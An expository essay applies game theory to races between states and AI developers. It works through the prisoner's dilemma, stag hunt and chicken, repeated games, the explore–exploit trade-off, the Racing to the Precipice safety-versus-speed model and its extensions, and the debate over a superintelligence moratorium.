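# Why states and AI developers fail to coordinate: defection, threats, and the choice between exploring and exploiting

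## The game theory needed to follow the cases

Governments and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for money, prestige and military strength. Many of them also fear that rushing could cause accidents, misuse or AI systems that escape human control. They would be better off if everyone kept to a slower pace rather than racing recklessly, but they often fail to agree on one, or agree and then break their word. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together.

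Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which one party's result depends on what another party does. Game theorists call the parties players and give each player a payoff for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the player likes that outcome. Payoffs include everything the player cares about, which for a state may include the safety of the whole world, so the analysis below does not assume that players are selfish.

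Suppose two powers, A and B, each have a leading AI programme. For the coming year, each must choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. Restraint means holding back its strongest systems while safety research catches up, and racing means developing AI capability as fast as possible. A's best response to a given choice by B is the option that gives A the higher payoff. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither power can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but both powers may still dislike it.

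### Three games from the same four numbers

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to build the three games that recur in writing about AI. Only their places change.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best outcome is to race while B holds back (a payoff of 5). The next best is for both to hold back (3), then for both to race (1), and the worst is for A to hold back while B races (0). B ranks the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

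| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 for restraint and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. Racing is A's dominant choice because it is better whatever B does, and by symmetry it is B's as well. The only equilibrium is joint racing, which gives each power 1, although both would prefer joint restraint, which gives each 3. Joint racing is therefore not Pareto optimal, meaning that some change could help one party without hurting another. A power defects when it breaks joint restraint, or declines to join it, in order to gain an advantage.

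The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. The prisoners come from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told to an audience of psychologists. According to the entry, a player with a dominant move needs to know only its own payoffs to choose it. Because racing dominates in the AI version of the game, better intelligence about B, or a hotline to B, does not by itself change A's decision to race.

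Swapping the two highest payoffs makes joint restraint worth 5 to A and racing alone worth only 3. A's payoffs might change this way if A came to think that a hurried AI project endangers A too.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to restrain if B restrains (5 against 3) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and both powers prefer joint restraint. This is the assurance game, also called the stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

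Which equilibrium the powers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will restrain. Restraint gives A an expected 5p + 0(1 − p). Racing gives 3p + 1(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when

5p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), that is, when p ≥ 1/3.

So A must be at least one-third confident that its rival will restrain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper on rival AI companies, makes the same comparison in general form and describes a trust threshold. The threshold can change a lot even when the order of the payoffs doesn't. Suppose A would permanently lose its security if it were left behind, so that outcome is worth −3 instead of 0. Restraint now requires 5p − 3(1 − p) ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3. The game is still an assurance game with the same two equilibria, but a power that thinks its rival is equally likely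 to restrain or race will restrain in the first version and race in the second.

In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice only if the other player also cooperates. An essay in the Yale Review of International Studies (2018), which sorts possible US-China dealings over AI into several games, wrongly calls cooperation the dominant strategy in this one. In its own table, an actor whose rival defects gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A government that accepted the essay's claim would think it enough for both sides to see the danger, and would neglect to reassure its rival. In the simulations of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings settled on the stag, which is the better equilibrium, but two AI agents playing each other settled on the hare in every setting.

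The third game is the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped. Joint racing is now the worst outcome (0), and holding back alone is the second worst (1).

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from two drivers who steer at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each power does best to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. The equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which one power races and the other holds back. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either power could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. Each wants to be the one that races, so each has a reason to look reckless.

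Chicken has one more equilibrium, in which both powers choose at random between restraint and racing. If B restrains with probability p, A is indifferent when 3p + (1 − p) = 5p, which gives p = 1/3. Each then restrains one time in three, and both race, the worst outcome for each, about four times in nine. The more confident A is that B will restrain, the more attractive racing becomes to A. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes this as an exception to its general advice that rivals should build confidence in each other.

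### The dispute over the entries

Much of the argument about whether to race for advanced AI is about which payoffs belong in the table. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they think advocates of a race have in mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The starting payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of them. They lower joint racing from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks. They lower racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead in AI might not let the leader dominate everyone else, given that rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Finally, they raise joint restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits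 of cooperation, perhaps helped by deterrence. The resulting payoffs are the same as those in the assurance game above.

The three changes to the payoffs are not equally important. After the doubts about dominance, racing alone and joint restraint are both worth 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is right in the strict sense, but racing is still never worse than restraint (3 against 3 if the rival restrains, 1 against 0 if it races). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a case as a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which it still seems rational to defect. The case for racing fails only when joint restraint rises to 5, and this change is the most speculative of the three because it depends on how much cooperation could achieve in practice. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow in a footnote that human extinction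 may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If so, joint racing in their opening table becomes worse than being left behind, which makes the game chicken.

There may also be no dilemma at all. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, and two who both play safe get 1 each. Game theorists call this deadlock. If the parties' preferences are like this, their racing is not a coordination failure, because they prefer it to both playing safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, where unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A party that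 puts the risk at 5 percent would therefore see deadlock in the same race where a party that puts it at 20 percent would see a dilemma.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) associates races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The paper also used a language model to match 1,612 catalogued AI risks to standard games. The 604 risks that involved real strategic interaction fitted three games on average. The matching was deliberately generous, so this average probably overstates the ambiguity, but it is still a reason not to treat the AI race as simply a prisoner's dilemma.

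*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) identified five conditions that make restraint more likely in arms rivalries, and they apply whichever table is right. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side gains little, joint cooperation brings large benefits, joint non-cooperation does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. The first four conditions correspond to the four entries in the table, and the fifth is p.

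### When the powers meet again

A and B choose more than once, so suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma above every year, with no fixed end. Suppose also that A values a payoff next year at δ (delta) times the same payoff this year, with δ between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Nash, in comments on a draft by Flood, already saw that δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another round. In the same comments, he described the strategy now known as the grim trigger, in which a player shows restraint until the first breach and races from then on.

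Suppose both powers adopt it. If A keeps to restraint, it gets 3 every year:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A cheats now, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, because B races from then on and A can do no better than race as well:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. The threat works if each power values the next year at least half as much as the present one. Cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in every year that follows, so the following years together must count for at least as much as the present one. The threat is also credible, because once B has started to race for good, A's best response is to race, and B's best response to that is to keep racing.

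A larger reward for cheating makes the condition stricter. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 3/4. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both powers know which round is the last. They have no future cooperation to lose in that round, so both race. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* repeats this reasoning back to the first round. People do not always behave this way. Flood and Dresher's two subjects played a hundred rounds without settling into constant defection, which Nash attributed to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through so many moves.

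People disagree about whether AI development has an endpoint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* calls the case for a definite endpoint speculative and says a perpetual race to stay ahead is quite possible, but it concedes that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once. The grim trigger would be least effective in that scenario, which is also the one that alarms people most, because there would be little chance to punish defection later.

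Two patient powers may still end up racing, because racing every year is also an equilibrium. If δ = 0.8 and each power chooses between the grim trigger and constant racing, two grim-trigger players get 15 each over the whole game, and two constant racers get 5 each. If one power plays the grim trigger and the other races, the racer gets 9 and the other gets 4. Since 15 beats 9 and 5 beats 4, each power does best by matching the other's strategy, which makes this an assurance game. A does better with the grim trigger if it believes the chance that B will also play it is above one in seven. At δ = 0.6, that chance must be above one in two. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on trust, and more patient powers need less of it.

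All of this assumes that each power can promptly see what the other has done. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for reciprocity between states. A power that cheats unnoticed for two years collects the payoff of 5 twice. Under a grim trigger, a single false report of cheating starts a race that never ends. This is a reason to prefer more forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move and both can still return to restraint.

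### Exploring and exploiting

Rivals also have to decide how much to find out before they commit. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gave this choice its standard form. In the cases that follow, exploring means spending time or money on an uncertain option to learn how good or dangerous it is, and exploiting means using the option that looks best on present knowledge. An organisation that only explores spends time or money on experiments but gets little use out of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with an inferior method that it has become good at.

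One developer with no rival is enough to show how the choice works. It has a training method that yields 1 a period. A new, untried method yields 2 a period with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and one trial reveals which. With three periods to go, staying with the known method yields 3. Trying the new one first leads to one of two histories:

- with probability 0.4 the method is good, and the developer keeps it for 2 + 2 + 2 = 6;
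- with probability 0.6 it is bad, and the developer loses a period and goes back, for 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

The average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, so exploring is better. With only one period to go, the trial yields 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average against a certain 1, so exploiting is better. The new method is no worse than before, but there are no later periods in which to use what the trial reveals.

A race that shortens the horizon therefore discourages exploring. A developer that expects a rival to win within the year will use the methods it already has rather than try an unproven safety technique or a potentially faster way of training. This choice depends on the same δ as the grim trigger. With no fixed end, exploring is worthwhile here as long as δ is at least 1/3, while restraint requires a δ of at least 1/2. δ falls as the end of the race seems nearer, so restraint breaks down before exploring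 does. Other payoffs would change these thresholds, but a lower δ would still make both restraint and exploring harder to sustain.

The example also assumes that a bad trial does no harm beyond one period. If it also did lasting damage worth 1, the average over three periods would fall from 3.6 to 3 and exploring would lose its advantage. Testing a dangerous system in a closed laboratory and testing it on the public are both exploring, but only the laboratory test comes close to the limited loss assumed in the example.

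March gives reasons to expect an organisation to explore too little even without a rival. The returns from exploration are less certain and come later, while exploitation brings quick, clear rewards that make the organisation better at what it already does. In his model of competition for first place, however, the value of variability depends on the number of rivals. Against a single rival, only average performance matters, so extra variability neither helps nor hurts. Against many rivals, variability helps, and a weak competitor has good reason to gamble on something untried. A contest between two states may therefore create different incentives to explore than one among a dozen firms, even before rivals begin to wait and learn from each other's trials.

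### Why agreement fails

Three kinds of trouble can stand behind the same failure to agree, and they call for different remedies.

The parties may want different things. In deadlock, both would rather race. In chicken, each wants the other to give way. One side's ambition can be enough to prevent joint restraint. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too and gets 1, although it would have kept to joint restraint. When the parties' aims conflict, the remedy is a bargain that divides the gains. Its terms depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

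Or the parties may believe different things. B's payoffs may look like a prisoner's dilemma only because B thinks the danger of racing is small. The payoffs in the Yale Review of International Studies essay consist of each state's perceived chances of a beneficial or a harmful AI, so the game can change when one state revises its estimates. If B is wrong about the risk, shared evidence might correct the mistake, but a concession from A would not. From outside, though, it is hard to tell whether a state doubts the danger or does not care about it.

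The remaining problem is that the parties cannot trust each other's promises. They may agree on every fact and both prefer joint restraint to a race, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and still race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes this to international anarchy, the absence of any authority that could enforce an agreement between states, and treats arming as each state's best choice whatever the others do. That is a bleaker reading of Jervis than the one in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, which stresses that he thought the problem was milder where defence had the advantage over attack and where defensive preparations looked different from offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart because the same model can serve both purposes.

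Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two remedies for distrust. Verification shows each side whether the other is complying, and enforcement reduces the payoff from defecting. In an assurance game, verification may be enough, because a power that can see its rival holding back wants to hold back too. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, verification alone achieves nothing, because a power gains by racing even when it knows its rival is holding back. Inspections help in a prisoner's dilemma only if a detected breach brings a penalty large enough to change the payoffs, or if the two sides will keep interacting, so that one can respond to the other's breach by racing too.

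## A race in which teams give up safety to finish first

A simple choice between restraint and racing leaves out how much safety work a developer cuts, which matters in practice. A developer may cut a little or a lot depending on how close its rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small model of this decision in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several later models extend it, including one of a moratorium between two states.

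In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only its AI affects the outcome. The probability that this AI works equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

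A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, meaning how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this model corresponds to the winner's advantage, and teams can have it without hating each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies and argues that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster, either because coming first may bring only a modest advantage or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

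### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard has two options. It can stay behind and let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − L, which gives it the higher score. It then wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − L. Overtaking is better when

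s − L > (1 − e)s, that is, when s > L/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it sets its safety level, s, to L/e, its lead divided by enmity, or to 1 if L/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. The laggard gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop every precaution to win, and it could overtake if the leader's safety level exceeded its lead. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. The laggard now gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and just under 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the laggard could get almost 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.35 by staying behind. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes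 every precaution and there is no risk.

The leader would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so the race does not change who wins. At enmity 0.5, full safety on both sides would give the leader a payoff of 1 and the laggard 0.5, while the race gives them 0.6 and 0.3. This coordination failure persists because full safety is not an equilibrium. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.7.

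At full enmity, the laggard gets 0 whether the leader's AI succeeds or causes a disaster. The laggard therefore gains nothing from joint safety, so the leader would have to offer it something else in return, such as a share of the winnings. That bargain would itself lower enmity, because the laggard would no longer get nothing when the leader won. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

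### What the teams know

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. A team can gain at most 1 by dropping its precautions, so capability matters more when μ is larger. Differences in capability usually settle the race when μ is 4, but when μ is 0.5, a weak team that drops its precautions can easily beat a stronger, careful one.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, all teams know every team's capability. For two teams, their formulas give the following risks of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities.

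| Enmity | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Two ignorant teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain, εes/μ, equals the loss, ε/2, when s = μ/(2e). With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, both teams choose complete safety (s = 1).

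With private information, a team's safety level depends on its own capability. For two teams, it equals that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A strong team can be careful because it expects to win, while a weak one takes risks.

Knowing a rival's position can be dangerous. Suppose there is full enmity, μ = 4, and the teams' capabilities are 3.0 and 2.9. If each team knows only its own capability, both consider themselves strong and take every precaution, because both capabilities are above 2. If each also knows the other's, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.1, cuts its safety level to 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

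If the capabilities are instead 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk. A leader that knows it is 1.1 ahead takes every precaution. Knowing the rival's capability therefore removes the risk when the gap is wide, although it creates risk when the gap is narrow.

Which effect is larger on average depends on μ, the weight of capability. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. For two teams, the chance of this falls as 1/μ². With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ. Public information is therefore much more dangerous than private information when μ is large, although both risks are lower than when μ is small.

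In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, but knowing every team's capability (public information) can be safer than knowing only their own (private information). The paper notes that this can happen when enmity and μ are both low. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent with public information and 56 percent with private information. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it says that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that has since seen its own systems work cannot return to that case.

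The claim that a wide gap is safe also depends on how the race works. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states decide when to deploy a risky technology. If they are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader, which fits the 2013 model. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, report that research on dynamic races of this kind found that a larger gap brings more risk when hostility is high. Timing probably explains the difference. In the 2013 model, a team that is far behind cannot win whatever it does, but a state that chooses when to deploy can use an unready system out of desperation.

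Letting rivals know one's position is also different from giving them one's discoveries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that publish every advance in capability immediately. No company can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so each bears all the danger it adds. In this ideal case, companies slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Partial sharing could therefore narrow the gaps between companies without removing the contest, a combination that is dangerous in the 2013 model.

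### More teams

Each extra team increases the risk, whether the teams have public information or none. At full enmity and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent with public information, and from 0 to 60 percent with none. With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 19 to 44 percent. At μ = 6, the same change lowers it from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend mergers, since splitting teams up would help only in special conditions and only if the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

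The risk falls in all three situations when capability matters more to winning, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage over its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change how much capability matters, since that depends mostly on the technology. They suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little reward.

### When luck can decide the race

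In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model of two states, a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. If the first state's score is k₁ and its rival's is k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the scores don't matter and each state wins half the time. A state with a score 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57 percent of the time at m = 1 and 86 percent at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the model becomes the one from 2013.

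The difference is easiest to see in a race between two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth enmity times s. The cut costs it ε/2 in added danger, because it wins half the time anyway. These balance when

s = 2 / (m × enmity),

or at 1 if this number is greater. At full enmity the risk of disaster is therefore zero when m is 2 or less, 50 percent when m is 4, and 90 percent when m is 20. In the 2013 model it would be 100 percent, because a leader with no lead can afford no safety at all.

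Luck weakens the case for secrecy. Close races make public information dangerous, but they quickly become safer as m falls, because a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins. With private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states, whose behaviour changes more slowly. In a setting with enmity 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6.

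This cut-off may not hold elsewhere, partly because the setting is almost exactly at the point where public and private information are equally risky when luck plays no part. The 2013 formulas put both risks at about 49 percent. The more robust finding is that anyone who argues for hiding capabilities needs evidence that small leads are decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had very uncertain results, and scientists still published important findings on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States was spending heavily on speed. The case fits the model, but the United States had also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which would explain much of the change.

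Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate private information with the missile competition of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, hoping the United States would think it was far behind and give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States had no proof of the gap, so it built faster. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. The model predicts this outcome for a state that thinks it is weak but doesn't know its rival's true position. The example is weak evidence about safety because it concerns the number of missiles built, not the precautions taken. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish races for a new technology from competitions to build more of an existing weapon.

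They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Real projects often run several dangerous tests before anyone wins, so the loser may cause a disaster too. If the loser accounts for part of the risk, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, and both become less careful. When no state knows any state's capability, including its own, enmity is full, and winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, each state chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner mattered, unless the cap at full safety applies. The 2013 model therefore understates the danger when the work leading up to a powerful AI is itself hazardous.

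### When the prize is far away

Teams in these models choose a safety level once and cannot react to a rival that neglects safety. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) let teams respond to each other over a race with many steps. At each step, safe teams spend resources on precautions, while unsafe teams skip them and move faster but risk a disaster. Teams receive a small benefit at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

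Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study which behaviour becomes common in a population where players tend to copy those who are doing better, with occasional errors. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they begin safely and then play tit-for-tat.

When the prize is near, it is worth far more than the benefits along the way, so we can work out the result from the prize alone. Suppose unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and face a disaster with probability r. We count the prize per round of work, scaled so that a safe player who won it alone would earn 1. Two safe players share the prize and earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe players also share it but finish sooner, so each earns 0.75(1 − r) on average. When r is above 1/3, both players earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

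However, an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 1.5(1 − r), where r is the risk of disaster, while the safe player gets nothing. Against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe play averages 1/4 and unsafe play averages 1.125(1 − r). Safe play is better only when r is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. When r is between 33 and 78 percent, all players would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

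In a simulated race of 100 steps with a 75 percent risk of disaster, always-unsafe players made up 81 percent of the population in the long run. When the risk was 90 percent, they nearly disappeared. Conditionally safe players did not change the outcome in either case.

Copying an opponent fails in this simulation because a conditionally safe player loses ground in the first round, then matches its opponent's speed and finishes just behind, which earns no part of the prize. The grim trigger fails near the end of a race because too few rounds remain for retaliation, but players in the simulation still had dozens. As in the 2013 model, the smallest lead decides the race. If luck mattered as much as it does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a player one step behind would still win almost half the time, and reciprocity would probably work better.

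When the prize is very distant, the benefits along the way matter more than the prize. A conditionally safe player then loses little in the first round and can stop its opponent from gaining an advantage in later ones. In two simulations with a million steps and the same 75 percent risk, players who were always unsafe made up only 13 and 20 percent of the population. Conditional safety worked best when monitoring was poor, while unconditional safety did better when monitoring usually exposed unsafe work.

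Han and colleagues conclude that a race needs outside rewards or penalties when the prize is near, but may need little intervention when it is distant. They add that claiming AGI is about to arrive could itself lead developers to cut corners on safety, because their behavior depends on how near they believe the prize is.

Their warning against excessive regulation is weaker because it considers only the racers' own payoffs. In the example, they would count unsafe development as the better collective outcome whenever the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, but the acceptable risk could be much lower if people outside the race would also suffer. The model also limits players to switching between safe and unsafe work, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause while safety research catches up.

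### When safety also needs resources

AI developers can use computing power, or compute, for safety research as well as for faster development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. As in most cases of the 2013 model, the danger rises with the number of firms, because the industry as a whole devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed when more firms share it.

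They also find that each firm can expect to gain from someone achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative, yet the firms still race. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer in a catastrophe even if it had stayed out, so it may as well try to win. A company that takes part in a race can therefore be sincere when it warns about it.

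According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that rivals should slow down if one company can credibly commit to more safety, which may leave every company better off. In the 2013 model, however, such a commitment can leave the leader worse off. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, as before, a leader that binds itself to full safety loses the race. The laggard becomes more careful, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect, but still overtakes the leader with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk falls from 40 percent to about 30 percent, while the leader's payoff falls from 0.6 to about 0.35.

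The two models differ on how much a team loses by slowing down. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a leader that gives up its advantage loses the race. In the 2026 model speed changes only the chance of coming first, so a cautious firm may still win. Speed also affects only the chance of winning in Gan's model, but that model gives a more modest estimate of what one company can achieve. When a single company adopts the pace that the companies would jointly prefer, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if every company had to follow the same rule.

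Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting compute can delay AGI but make it less safe. When there are many firms, restricting compute reduces the risk. A government that wants to limit compute would therefore need to know which side of the critical number its industry is on. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough resources for both safety and capability.

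This result depends on the assumption that speed and safety draw on the same limited resources. The 2013 model does not assume this, but a compute limit can also raise the risk in that model. A limit that halved every team's capability would also halve the leader's advantage. A lead of 0.3 would become 0.15, and at full enmity the risk would rise from 70 to 85 percent. A limit that took the same amount of capability from every team would leave the lead and the risk unchanged. Two limits that remove the same total compute could therefore have different effects on safety, depending on how much they take from each team.

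In the model presented in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper compute can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more compute. If safety improves faster, limiting compute reduces safety more than performance. Researchers could study which improves faster by measuring both as AI systems grow, but the answer might be different for preventing harmful replies than for keeping a powerful system under control.

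## A moratorium between two states

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. The statement called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

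Most critics doubted that such a ban was feasible. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion to invest. It warned that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. On this view, a state would be foolish to stop even if it would prefer that everyone stop. Roussel and colleagues, however, use game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

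### If only relative power matters

The case against a moratorium is clearest when states care about power relative to their rivals. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that racing is then the dominant choice. They count this pressure to race among the forces that could lead economies to deploy AI faster than people can check its work.

In the simplest case of this kind, a state's payoff is its own power minus its rival's. Suppose racing adds 1 to a state's power. If both states hold back or both race, each gets 0. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. Each state therefore does better by 1 if it races, whatever its rival does.

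A disaster that took 10 units of power from each state would not change this payoff, which is the difference between their power, so neither state would give up anything to avoid it. The game is also not a prisoner's dilemma, because joint racing is no worse for either state than joint restraint. Two states with these preferences would gain nothing from a moratorium, so their race would not be a coordination failure.

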